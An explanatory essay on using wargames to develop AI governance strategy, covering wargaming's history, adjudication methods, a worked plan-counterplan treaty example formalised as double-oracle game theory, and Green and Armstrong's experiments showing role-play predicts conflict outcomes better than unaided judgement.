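# Wargaming as a way to think through strategy about AI

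## What a wargame is and how a cycle of plan, counterplan and mitigation runs

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players with opposed goals make decisions that change what happens next. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and test plans, and companies, emergency services and aid organisations now use them too. The conflict need not be a war. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) lists political crises, disaster responses and technology problems among the subjects people have gamed. Since 2017 researchers have also run games about the development of artificial intelligence (AI), with players acting as governments and technology companies.

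A wargame (a "game" for short) gives someone looking for a strategy an opponent, which is hard to get elsewhere. One side states a plan. The other side looks for the best way to defeat it, and the first side then has to repair the plan or drop it. One such round is a cycle of plan, counterplan and mitigation. A person can also attempt the cycle alone by imagining the opponent's reply, so the case for wargames as a source of strategy depends on whether a real opponent's reply is better.

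### Origins

Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, created the modern wargame in the 1820s. They wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres and called the game Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame". According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the chief of the Prussian General Staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army, and other countries soon copied it. In the classic arrangement, the two sides and the umpires each have their own table. The umpires decide the results of the players' moves and tell each side only what they think it would know. Rigid Kriegsspiel settles results with rules and mathematical tables, while free Kriegsspiel leaves them to an expert's judgement. Wargaming has also been used for non-military problems. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, writes in the Bundeswehr's wargaming handbook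 that he used it to think through the next wave of coronavirus infections when he led the federal government's crisis team.

The dispute between rules and judgement resumed in the 1950s at RAND, the American research institute, where mathematicians and social scientists built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". Today's open-ended political games descend from the social scientists' version, in which players described in words what they would do. Role-play about AI began in the same free style. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with no fixed structure that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge tried out in July 2017. More than 30 events followed in the next two years or so, with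 between 3 and 70 participants each. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race between states and companies to build advanced AI, grew out of these events.

### What sets a wargame apart

There is no agreed definition of a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence found NATO's official definition inadequate because it described a simulation of a military operation and left out the players. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* gives a wargame three essential elements: players make decisions, something resists them, and they have to respond to the consequences. Working out those consequences is called adjudication.

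The definitions differ most on whether the resistance has to come from a live opponent. Peter Perla, author of the standard work *The Art of Wargaming*, refers to "players representing the opposing sides" in a definition quoted in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, and the UK Ministry of Defence calls the adversarial element perhaps the key characteristic. NATO Allied Command Transformation also accepts resistance from scarce resources, missing information or scripted injects, which are events that the organisers introduce into a session. The narrower definition is better for finding strategies, because only a live opponent can look for weaknesses in a plan that a player has just thought of.

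Many tabletop exercises lack an opponent whose moves change what happens next. Participants in assigned roles respond to a scenario, with or without an opponent, and in scripted exercises the next event (an "inject") arrives whatever they decide. Some purposes don't need an opponent. *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, a set of university teaching slides from Future of Security, advises students to leave the adversary out if their question is about coordination. The names are not a reliable guide, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues class Intelligence Rising as a tabletop exercise although its teams compete and their moves change the game world. It is safer to ask whether any participant wants the plan to fail and whether that person's moves affect what happens next.

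A written scenario describes a plausible future so that planners can prepare for it. Herman Kahn pioneered the technique at RAND in the 1960s, and Shell made it famous during the 1973 oil crisis. A scenario may contain a clever adversary, but one author, or one team with a shared view, chooses all of its moves.

Computer simulations run a model forward in time. They can determine the results of decisions in a wargame, but NATO Allied Command Transformation does not count an exercise as a wargame if software also makes all the decisions. Hogan and Brennen, who wrote software in which language models act as the players, accept that "simulated wargame" is the correct term for a fully automated one.

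Of the methods related to wargaming, game theory is the least similar, despite its name. Roungas and colleagues describe it as the study of mathematical models of conflict and cooperation between rational actors. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) contrasts military games with abstract ones, in which a payoff matrix lists what each player gains from every combination of actions and the game has no state of its own. Because the matrix lists every move beforehand, an analyst can calculate a best response, the move that does best against a given move by the other side. Wargamers also look for something like a best response, but in situations where nobody has a complete list of moves.

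### One cycle, step by step

In an invented example, one team plays a government that wants to know about every very large AI training run on its territory. The other plays a company that wants to train a very large model without telling anyone.

The umpire begins by describing the starting situation: the date, the events so far, what each side controls and what each side wants. The organisers write down the assumptions they built in, so that people can later tell whether a result came from the players or the set-up.

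The teams then plan in separate rooms. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes AI games in which each turn has a phase for negotiation and phases for private and for public actions. The government team decides that every data centre above a certain size must register. The company team leases one huge data centre and starts training. Each team enters its move on a turn sheet, which should also have room for its reasons. Requests for information are worth keeping too, since they show what a team thought it needed to know. Observers take notes on the discussion, including ideas the team considered and dropped. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends at least one or two analysts for each team.

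Both teams commit to their moves before seeing each other's, and the umpire resolves the moves together. Moves are kept secret because a team that could see its opponent's move first would never have to act on a guess. In the first turn, a team therefore has to base its counterplan on what it expects its opponent to do, and it can't respond to the actual move until the next turn.

In the example, the umpire rules that the register exposes the company's data centre within months. The record should include both this result and the reasoning behind it, because a reader who rejects the reasoning will want to discard the result.

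The umpire now describes the new situation, telling everyone what is public and each team privately what only it would know. In Avin and colleagues' games, a turn represents one or two years and a game usually lasts four to eight turns, so players have to deal with the consequences of their earlier decisions. According to the US Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015), players also often find that the game cannot continue until they make a decision nobody anticipated.

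In the second turn the company, having read the rule, splits its training run across several sites that are each too small to register. The government, believing the rule has worked, hires inspectors. The umpire decides that the training goes more slowly and that the inspectors find nothing. By the third turn the government team has worked out why, and it moves the duty to report from the owner of the building to whoever sells the computing time, which the company will also try to get around.

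A team can make such a repair during the game, with the damage from the earlier mistake still in place, or between games, when it can start again with the better plan. In both cases somebody has to write the repair down at once. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a log of lessons open to all participants throughout play, because people otherwise forget the lessons by the end. When the aim is to find strategies, the most useful entry gives the plan, the counterplan that beat it, the assumption that proved false (here, that a large training run needs a large building) and the repair.

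The debrief comes last. Avin and colleagues reveal whatever was still hidden and ask players to judge how well their role met its goals. They also have players record what surprised them and where they disagree with how the facilitator resolved an action. The government team might learn then that the company had kept a second site abroad since the first turn, a weakness that play never exposed. A written exit survey helps collect quieter players' views. All this goes into the after-action report, the written account of what players did and what the organisers concluded from it.

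### Ways of deciding what happens

Much of a wargame's worth depends on adjudication, which is how the results of players' moves are decided. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four kinds. In rigid adjudication, results follow from predetermined rules and data. In free adjudication, the umpire decides using professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication uses rules but lets the umpire overrule them, and in consensual adjudication the players and umpires agree on the result. The four kinds differ in how much they let players invent.

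Fixed rules treat all players alike and make sessions comparable, but they limit players to moves the designer foresaw. Hogan and Brennen mention two games for language models, one that permitted 7 types of move and another that permitted 27. If the rules of the data-centre game don't cover bribery, the company cannot bribe an inspector, even if a real company would easily think of it.

Dice, cards and random-number tables add luck to a wargame. Players can still propose anything, provided someone sets the odds. But a single roll can make a sound plan fail, and the team may then change a part of it that had no flaw. Umpires who dislike freak results may be tempted to push outcomes towards the average. The UK Ministry of Defence warns against this because it can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

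Under free judgement, a player can attempt anything a real actor could, which is called a free-form move. The weakness of this method is its reliance on the umpire's judgement. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in their early games depended heavily on the facilitator's model of the world, which they tried to keep sound by following the research literature. This is a bigger problem in games about AI than in games about infantry, because an officer judging an attack on a ridge can compare it with many real attacks, while an umpire judging whether a company could hide a breakthrough for two years has very little evidence to use.

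In a matrix game, the players help judge whether an action succeeds. (The name is unrelated to the payoff matrix of game theory.) A player proposes an action and gives several reasons why it should succeed, other players give reasons why it might not, and a short discussion leads to a ruling, sometimes with the help of dice. In an example from Future of Security, a state governor orders the evacuation of coastal counties. The governor argues that a hurricane will arrive in 18 hours, that buses and shelters are ready, and that the last storm without an evacuation killed 200 people. A county mayor replies that the roads will jam within six hours, that 30 per cent of residents have no transport, and that a false alarm would cost $50 million and reduce trust in later warnings. The umpire rules that the order goes out, 60 per cent of people comply and the highways clog.

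This procedure leaves players almost all their freedom, and the objections to a plan show what needs fixing. The obvious risk is that a fluent speaker wins the argument over someone with a better plan. In a study quoted in the Information Professionals Association's *Wargames Evolve*, John Curry judges matrix games more suitable for conflicts with many sides than for those with two, and potentially useful where strategies are not apparent at the start. AI strategy seems to fit that description.

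No method gives players full freedom and also makes games fully comparable. In *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, Shubik and Brewer (1971) set out the complaints that nobody can replicate a free-form game and that a rigid one normally blocks any branch its designer left out. Avin and colleagues ran unstructured games that covered topics from espionage to religion, but they found patterns hard to identify and expected a more structured version to make them clearer. Intelligence Rising combines the two approaches, with set rules for research and free-form moves for policy.

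### Four purposes, and which of them a search for strategies needs

Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in policy games, sorts them by purpose into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. Alternative conditions games compare decisions made in different circumstances to find out how the circumstances affect them. Innovation games are for finding options that break with the status quo, and evaluation games are for judging players' actions against a standard. The first two types help researchers understand a problem, and the last two help them address it. System exploration and innovation games belong to an early stage of research, while alternative conditions and evaluation games belong to a mature one.

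A search for new strategies needs innovation games above all, and these need free-form moves, because the designer has already thought of any option on a preset list. The search also needs some evaluation, because every counterplan tests a plan, and players must know what counts as failure before they can say that the plan has failed. But a plan that survives has only beaten the opponents in that game, and NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions that wargames are not validation tools by themselves.

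A wargame about AI may need to start earlier, with system exploration, because Avin and colleagues regard it as an open question which organisations and roles will matter. At this stage, broad questions from a sponsor tend to produce areas for later analysis, while focused ones tend to produce more specific hypotheses, according to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*.

Alternative conditions games become useful once there is a strategy worth keeping. Organisers can replay the data-centre game with, say, a second government that refuses to cooperate, to see whether the reporting rule still works. One replay proves little, because players choose differently even from an identical start, so a different result may come from the new players rather than the new condition.

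## Why an opponent finds moves that a lone analyst misses

The economist Thomas Schelling, who played in crisis games with US and NATO officials in the early 1960s, thought that no amount of effort would let a planner working alone imagine every reply an opponent might make. In his 1987 essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises", he wrote that a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", and he called this an impossibility theorem. The blog post *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes the passage at length.

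Schelling reached the theorem after setting aside weaker reasons for playing games. Games motivate people, who learn the streets of Berlin faster by playing than by studying a map. They also let officials try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, and mock their own side's ideas at little risk. He thought these advantages were important but granted that they don't rule out getting the same results, in principle, from ordinary analysis.

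Taken strictly, the theorem shows only that an analyst can't list what would never occur to her, and it doesn't address games. Her opponent has the same limitation, so two people do better than one only where their blind spots differ. Even then, they may not need to play a game, since a colleague who commented on the plan in writing might supply the missing move.

Schelling gave part of the answer in 1964, when he, Robert Levine and William Jones argued about crisis games in drafts circulated within RAND. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts the exchange, which Levine still found relevant in 1991 and republished as Levine, Schelling and Jones's *Crisis games 27 years later*. Schelling defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning or has already decided. Two such centres can misread, bluff and intimidate each other,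 which isn't possible for one person working alone or for a team that works everything out together.

### What an opponent adds to a critical reader

An opponent may know things that the planner doesn't. In the data-centre example, a company team with an engineer on it will think of splitting a training run across sites sooner than a government team of lawyers. Professional training also seems to affect which moves people are willing to make. In RAND's rival Cold War games, the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists showed restraint, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). That contrast is only suggestive, because the two groups also played different games.

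Knowledge is the part of an opponent's contribution that a planner can most easily get without a game, for example by interviewing an engineer. But in an interview the planner has to know what to ask, while an engineer on the opposing team will raise a weakness in the plan unprompted, because exploiting it helps her side win. Something similar can happen within a team. MIT Political Science's *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT* describes simulations in which players from different backgrounds have to deal with and learn from one another throughout.

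The opponent also wants the plan to fail, which is a strong reason to keep looking for objections. A planner has little reason to look for more once the known ones have answers. A devil's advocate, someone told to argue against a plan, supplies some of the same pressure without a game. An opponent who wants to win can also reveal a difference in aims that the planner has overlooked. In a 1962 game about Vietnam, described in War on the Rocks, the red team explained that it meant to win even if that took years, while the American side seemed to be trying not to lose.

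Players don't automatically have this wish. David Banks, who teaches wargaming at King's College London, argues in Lux Capital's *Why immersion — and not realism — is critical for wargaming* that players have to be drawn into a game before they will play it authentically. Even absorbed players may hold back. Schelling told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that he had expected it to be easy to set up crises that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he joined was designed to study what would happen at the headquarters of the US strategic bomber force, but after many games, nothing much had ever happened there. The control team fed both sides misinformation to provoke them, but this rarely worked.

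Schelling gave two explanations. Senior American officials were too cautious to be reckless even in play, and they assumed that the Soviets were equally cautious. The second explanation is more troubling for anyone who wants to learn about an adversary. The red team was a live opponent with its own room and its own secrets, but its members were Americans who played the Soviets much as they themselves would have acted. The games may have given a fair picture of how such officials would act in a crisis, but they were much weaker evidence of how the Soviets would act.

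Hidden intentions are harder to reproduce alone than knowledge or motive, because a person playing both sides knows what each side means by every move. In a real crisis, much depends on whether the other side understands a move as intended. Schelling's example was the 1962 blockade of Cuba, which he saw as President Kennedy's best way to convey his intentions to Khrushchev. Kennedy believed the Soviet leader paid no attention to words: "He has to see you move." To find out whether such a message will get through, a planner needs somebody who doesn't already know what it means. In the 1964 exchange, Schelling compared this to a picture with a face hidden in it. The artist who hid the face can't judge how hard it is to find and has to show the picture to someone else.

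The same problem would arise in a game about AI if one government paused its largest training run as a gesture of goodwill. The rival team would see only that the computers were idle, and might conclude that the run had finished or moved elsewhere. An analyst writing both parts could include that misreading only if they thought of it, and would have no way to tell how likely it was.

Finally, players can't take back their earlier choices. An analyst who dislikes where a line of play is going can go back and change an earlier choice, often without noticing. A team that sent its reserves to the wrong place on the first day doesn't have them on the third. Schelling told WGBH that one lesson of the games about Berlin was that promptness often mattered more than scale. A platoon could do the job if it was available within 24 hours. Without it, the players needed a company, and if no company was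 ready within 72 hours, they needed something larger.

Another game tested a new procedure that the American, British, French and German governments had agreed on, which divided a crisis into stages and settled the decisions for each stage in advance. After about two and a half days of play, everyone agreed that its main effect was that players now used the same arguments to dispute which stage they were in instead of what to do next. The plan had looked like a way to save time, and it took people with a stake in the answer to reveal the problem. Anyone drafting a policy that takes effect when an AI system reaches a defined level of capability might expect similar arguments about whether it has reached that level.

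### Stories that players live through

Peter Perla and ED McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, centre their explanation of wargaming on the consequences players face. In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), they call a game a "story-living" experience. The designers write part of the story in advance, and the players make up the rest through what they decide, do and say to one another. Unlike someone reading a novel about a crisis, a player must act, explain the action to colleagues and cope with the result. Perla and McGrady think that this makes the experience closer to real life than a book or film, and that players therefore remember it better and are readier for the stress of a real emergency.

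The theory is plausible but has little scientific support. Perla and McGrady cite, for instance, an experiment in which students read one of two passages about George Washington's election. Those whose passage built up suspense took longer to confirm that he was the first president, as if they had briefly doubted it. Perla and McGrady acknowledge that the experiment "doesn't prove much". Even if games do change people in the way the two describe, the change may not leave them better informed.

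Perla and McGrady make this point with Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack that two American research centres ran in June 2001. The players were former governors and senior health and security officials, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Nunn later told Congress about the shock and horror of the simulated weeks and said the game had convinced him the country was unprepared. Perla and McGrady think that infection rate was far too high, and they add that other exercises have since applied some of Dark Winter's assumptions to other diseases.

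The players' desperation was real, but it followed from an infection rate that the designers had chosen before the game. Playing well could not have exposed the error in that rate, because the players had accepted it as part of the game's world. A live opponent tests the planner's assumptions, but not those that the designers share with both teams, and playing the game may make those shared assumptions more convincing. Levine had already worried in 1964 that players might come to see the one scenario they played as more probable than all those they never explored, and that readers might mistake a game's result for a confirmed policy conclusion.

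Perla and McGrady also describe an error of omission, the "sanitary fantasy", in which designers assume that nothing embarrassing will happen and nobody on their own side will misbehave. Their example is a game about the Iraq war that leaves out anything like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. A red team reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because even expert red teams are, in their words, "slaves to their own worldviews". The equivalent in a game about AI might be a laboratory whose staff always follow its safety policy.

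### The cycle as an algorithm

Banks says that when he learned statistics, he could eventually find every assumption of a method written out, in English and as an equation, and decide whether to accept it. He looked for the same foundation in the wargaming literature and didn't find it. A branch of game theory offers something close to such a foundation for the cycle of plan and counterplan. It covers only part of what happens in a wargame, but it shows which conditions the cycle needs to work.

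Write L(d, a) for the loss when the planner uses plan d and the opponent answers with attack a. Let S be the list of attacks that the planner has thought of. The planner chooses the plan whose worst loss over that list is smallest:

minimise, over all plans d, the maximum of L(d, a) for a in S.

The opponent then searches all possible attacks, including those outside S, for a best response, the one that does the most damage to the chosen plan. If that attack is already in S, the process stops. If not, the planner adds it to S and chooses again.

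The process can stop once the opponent's best response to the plan is already on the list of attacks, because no other plan then has a lower worst-case loss. The plan can't lose more to an unlisted attack than to the worst one on the list, and every other plan loses at least that much to some attack on the list.

Suppose several countries are negotiating a treaty that limits the size of AI training runs, and they can afford only one inspection scheme. Under plan D1, they spend the whole budget on inspecting declared data centres. Under D2, they spend it all on searching for secret ones, and under D3 they divide it between the two. A country that wants to cheat can exceed the limit at a declared site (A1), build a secret site (A2) or rent computing time in a country outside the treaty (A3). The figures are invented and give the percentage chance that a breach goes undetected.

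| Plan | A1: declared site | A2: secret site | A3: rented abroad | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: inspect declared sites | 10 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| D2: search for secret sites | 70 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| D3: divide the money | 35 | 35 | 45 | 45 |

A planner who has considered only the opponent's move A1 picks plan D1 and expects a loss of 10. The opponent replies with A2, which raises the loss to 80. Across both moves, the worst-case losses are 80 for D1, 70 for D2 and 35 for D3, so the planner switches to D3. In the second round the opponent finds A3, which raises D3's worst-case loss to 45. D3 is still the best plan, since the worst cases for D1 and D2 are still 80 and 70, and the opponent has no more damaging move. Over the two rounds, the planner's exposure falls from 80 to 45.

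Much depends on keeping the list of past attacks. Suppose a planner forgets old attacks and answers only the latest one. Against A2 the best plan is D2, with a loss of 20. The opponent then goes back to A1, which raises the loss under D2 to 70. Against A1 the best plan is D1, so the opponent returns to A2, and the cycle repeats forever. The planner never considers D3, because it isn't the best answer to either attack alone. A government that rewrites its rules after each scandal to prevent a repeat of that scandal may be in a similar position. In a wargame, the log of counterplans protects against this, provided the team checks each repair against every entry.

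If nobody thinks of A3, play stops after the first repair with an apparent worst case of 35. Both sides agree that the opponent has run out of ideas, but the true worst case is 45. The planner has still chosen the right plan in this example. Even so, a country willing to accept a risk of 40 but not 45 would sign a treaty it should have refused. With other figures, the plan could be wrong too. If D3's worst case under A3 were 90 instead of 45, the planner would have settled on the worst of the three plans.

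An opponent can be useful without being perfect. Suppose that in the first round the cheating country had missed A2 and replied to D1 with A3, for a loss of 50. The planner, now aware of A1 and A3, would see worst cases of 50 for D1, 70 for D2 and 45 for D3, and would move to D3 immediately. The planner learns something from any reply that does more damage than expected. The opponent has to find the best attack only if the planner wants to claim that no further attack exists.

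### When the process is sure to end in the right place

In the treaty example, the planner had every plan available from the start, and only the list of attacks grew. Mutapcic and Boyd (2008), in *Cutting-Set Methods for Robust Convex Optimization with Pessimizing Oracles*, study this one-sided method, in which one procedure improves the plan and another searches for its worst case. They prove that the method converges on the best robust plan if the worst-case search is exact. They say an approximate search is often the best anyone can do, and report that the method seems to work very well in practice with one, subject to the errors in that search.

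In a wargame the planner also has to discover plans. The "double oracle" algorithm of McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, lets both sides' lists of options grow, using an oracle, or procedure that returns a best response, for each side. In their problem, a robot has to cross a room while an adversary's hidden sensors watch for it. Each round, the algorithm solves the small game in which the robot may use only the paths found so far and the adversary only the sensor positions found so far. The solution may be a mixture, in which each side picks among its options with fixed probabilities so that the other can't predict the choice. The algorithm then computes each side's best response to the other's mixture, from all possible paths and positions, and adds both responses to the lists.

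Double oracle also solves the treaty example when it starts with only D1 and A1. The first round adds A2 and the second adds D2. In the third round, the planner's best strategy with the two known plans is to choose between them at random, using D1 with probability 5/12 and D2 with probability 7/12, for an average loss of 45 against either known attack. The opponent's best response to that strategy is A3, which raises the loss to about 56. The planner's best response to the opponent's mixture, half A1 and half A2, is D3, which lowers the loss to 35. So the value of the full game must lie between 35 and 56. D3 and A3 join the lists, and the fourth round ends with D3 against A3 at a loss of 45. Randomizing no longer helps the planner, because D3 and A3 are best responses to each other.

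McMahan and colleagues prove that the algorithm always reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. The proof assumes that each side has a finite number of moves, that both oracles return true best responses, and that one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. If the lists keep growing, they eventually contain every move, and the small game becomes the whole game. In practice the algorithm usually stops much sooner. On seven versions of the robot problem, it needed between 14 and 47 rounds, because most paths are too poor ever to be a best response.

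The guarantee doesn't cover speed, however. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that tens or hundreds of rounds tend to be enough even in very large games, but they also construct games in which the algorithm is impractically slow. In one of them, both players name a number and the higher number wins, but a player who wins by exactly one scores double. The best response is always one more than the opponent's highest number so far, so the players climb one step at a time even though they could have jumped to the top. If each number stands for a sequence of 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are about a million numbers, and the climb from a random start takes hundreds of thousands of rounds on average. Two sides that always answer with the smallest sufficient improvement can play for a very long time without reaching the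 strategies they would eventually settle on.

Human play meets none of the three conditions. Players can make free-form moves, which have no complete list, finite or infinite. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) extends the method to some infinite sets of moves, in games where a move can be any point in a continuous range, and still guarantees an approximate equilibrium. But that guarantee requires a bounded range and losses that change smoothly across it, and moves such as bribing an inspector and building a secret site aren't points on a common scale.

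A team of players offers the best reply it can think of in the time available, which could fall far short of the best response when the team stands in for an AI system more capable than any of its members. An umpire judges the planner's losses and may overestimate or underestimate them. Governments and AI companies are also rarely complete enemies. Both sides of an AI race lose if an accident kills people in both countries, so the attack that hurts the planner most may be one that no real opponent would choose.

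People also get few rounds. An AI game of four to eight turns allows fewer counterplans than the easiest of the robot problems needed. When the players stop, they also have no equivalent of the algorithm's upper and lower bounds, which show after every round how far the current answer could still be from the true one. A wargame may end because time ran out, the opponent was tired, or the plan was sound, and the players may not be able to tell which.

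If the umpire rules correctly, a counterplan that beats the plan exposes a real weakness, however the players found it. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the plan is sound. Considering more attacks can make the plan's estimated worst case worse but never better, so the estimate at any stage errs towards optimism, apart from errors in the umpire's figures.

### What repetition buys

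Playing the game again with different people is the natural remedy for a missing A3, but a move can still be absent after several games. If a move comes up in a fraction p of the games that players of this kind would play, the chance that it is absent from n independent games is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, on the share of games in which a move that has not appeared in n games would occur.

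If nobody tries a move in one game, the move could still occur in up to 95 per cent of games (at 95 per cent confidence), so a single game is almost no evidence of how common it is. The limit falls to 53 per cent after 4 games without the move, 26 per cent after 10, and about 7 per cent after 43, the number in the Intelligence Rising record. Getting it down to 1 per cent takes 299 games, far more than most organisers could run.

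Repeating a wargame seems more useful for finding moves than for ruling them out. An attack with a one in ten chance of appearing in any one game has a 34 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 4 games and a 99 per cent chance in 43. A few dozen games can therefore help a good deal in finding strategies, but they can't show that the search is complete.

All these figures are right only if the games are independent, and games seldom are. The same organisers write the scenario, the same umpires decide what works, and the players often come from the same profession and have read the same papers. If 43 games came from 4 groups of people, and everyone in a group thought exactly alike, the right figure would be the one for 4 games.

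A blind spot that everybody shares is even worse. If the background paper leads every team to believe that the treaty covers all the world's large computers, playing hundreds more games won't make them any more likely to try A3, renting computing time abroad. The formula would correctly estimate that such players hardly ever make this move, but that wouldn't show what a real government might do. So a fifth game with smugglers, accountants or chip salesmen on the opposing team is probably worth more than several more games with the usual experts.

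### Could a patient analyst play both sides?

The formal model might seem to make a live opponent unnecessary, because double oracle is a single program that plays both sides without self-deception. Zhang and Sandholm mention that variants of it have succeeded at the video game StarCraft and at a version of the board game Stratego, both of which have too many strategies to list. Anyone with the complete treaty table could find D3 by hand in a minute.

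The objection is right about problems like StarCraft, where the rules determine which moves exist and what follows from them. A program can search for a best response and be sure that any reply it finds is legal and works. The treaty planner's difficulty comes before any search, because the table has no column for A3. Patience helps more with searching a known set of moves than with noticing that the set is too small.

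A lone analyst can foresee some of an opponent's moves by reading the history of smuggling, interviewing engineers and going through a treaty clause by clause, asking how to evade each one. In *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict*, Davis and Arquilla (1991) recommend developing at least two semi-formal models of the opponent and using both throughout the analysis and the decision. For the treaty, one model might be a government that cheats only when it feels sure of escaping detection, and the other a government that believes its rival is already cheating. A plan that does well against only one of them needs more work. An analyst with two such models may well foresee more than a red team whose members all assume that the other side is as cautious as they are.

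A lone analyst can also run through fifty cycles in the time it takes to find a date when a dozen officials are free, and can return to any branch to try a different reply, which live players can rarely do. An analyst who wants to be bound by earlier decisions can write down each move and refuse to take it back.

But when an analyst plays both sides 43 times, the games aren't independent, because an assumption that kept the analyst from seeing a weakness while writing the plan is likely to do so again in each game. If the assumption is strong enough, 43 games reveal no more than one. The analyst also can't forget the plan to see how it looks from outside, just as Schelling's artist can't stop seeing the hidden face. Two analysts could avoid much of this difficulty by exchanging written moves without discussing them, but that exchange would already be a wargame.

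It therefore seems sensible for one person to work through the plan patiently first and fix every weakness they can find alone, so that the opponents don't spend an expensive day on those. How much a live opponent adds after that is an empirical question, and researchers have tested part of it by comparing role-players' predictions with the decisions people later made in real conflicts.

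## Experiments on predicting what an opponent will do

Two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green in New Zealand and J. Scott Armstrong at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the main tests. They described real conflicts to people who didn't recognise them and asked what the parties had decided. Some thought about the question alone. Others role-played the parties and negotiated, and the researchers treated their decisions as forecasts. The role-players were right about twice as often.

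*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes a company that ignored a forecast made by role-play. In 1999 the New Zealand government split its electricity generator into three, and executives of a private rival, Contact Energy, played the managers of the generating companies in simulated trading. The executives dismissed the results because they differed so much from how they thought the market would behave. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future", and that Contact had lost out by ignoring it. Companies are more likely to report a success like this than a role-play that misled them, so Green set out to compare the methods systematically.

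### The Euphrates dispute

One of the conflicts Green used was a 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq over the river Euphrates. Syria had built a dam and begun to fill its reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Both countries moved troops to their border, and Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Saudi Arabia then called the two governments to a meeting.

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reprints the materials, in which Syria appears as "Midistan", Iraq as "Deltaland" and Saudi Arabia as "Concordia". A description of about a page covers the history of the dispute up to the day of the meeting. The five roles are a foreign minister and a military adviser for each rival, and a minister from Concordia who mediates. Each role sheet is a paragraph or two long. Midistan's minister, for instance, reads that his country has acted responsibly in a difficult situation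 it didn't create. The meeting has to end with one of three statements: Midistan releases more water, Deltaland orders the bombing of the dam, or Deltaland declares war.

In Green's role-plays, students read their own role and then the description of the conflict. They put on name badges and met in character. They could talk privately or in formal meetings, and improvise as long as they stayed true to the description. At the end, the players matched their group's decision to one of the listed options. If time ran out, they recorded what they thought the group would have decided. Each group produced one forecast, which counted as right if it matched the real decision.

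*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compares three ways of predicting Syria's decision to release more water. Nine of the ten role-playing groups reached that outcome. Six of eight game theorists predicted it, as did 51 per cent of the students who worked from the same description without acting it out. A random guess had a one in three chance of being right.

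### Results across the conflicts

Green's first paper covered six conflicts. On average, game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, students using their own judgement 28 per cent and role-players 64 per cent. In one of the six, the Panalba case, players formed the board of a drug company in conflict with its customers, but nobody played the customers. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated the averages without that case. The game theorists' score fell to 28 per cent, close to the students' 27 per cent, while role-players scored 61 per cent.

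Armstrong excluded Panalba after seeing the results, and it was the only conflict in which the game theorists had beaten the role-players (by 84 per cent to 76). He had a reason that predated the study, since he had already argued that role-playing is most suitable for conflicts in which the parties interact. The role-players' lead is large with or without Panalba, but whether the game theorists did any better than the students depends on whether it is included.

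Green then added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict, including the Euphrates dispute. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts with interaction. It also includes results for experts who used structured analogies, a method of forecasting from similar past cases that Green and Armstrong tested on the same conflicts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Experts using analogies | Role-players |
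|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Appliance maker proposes a sales scheme to supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Telephone company makes a hostile takeover bid | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
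| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Syria and Iraq dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses demand higher pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

The averages come from 354 forecasts from students using their own judgement, 101 from 23 game theorists, 97 from experts using analogies and 105 from role-playing groups. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, mostly academics, students and managers, how accurate each method would be, and hardly any of them expected this ranking. Their median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists, 40 per cent for role-players and 30 per cent for novices using their own judgement.

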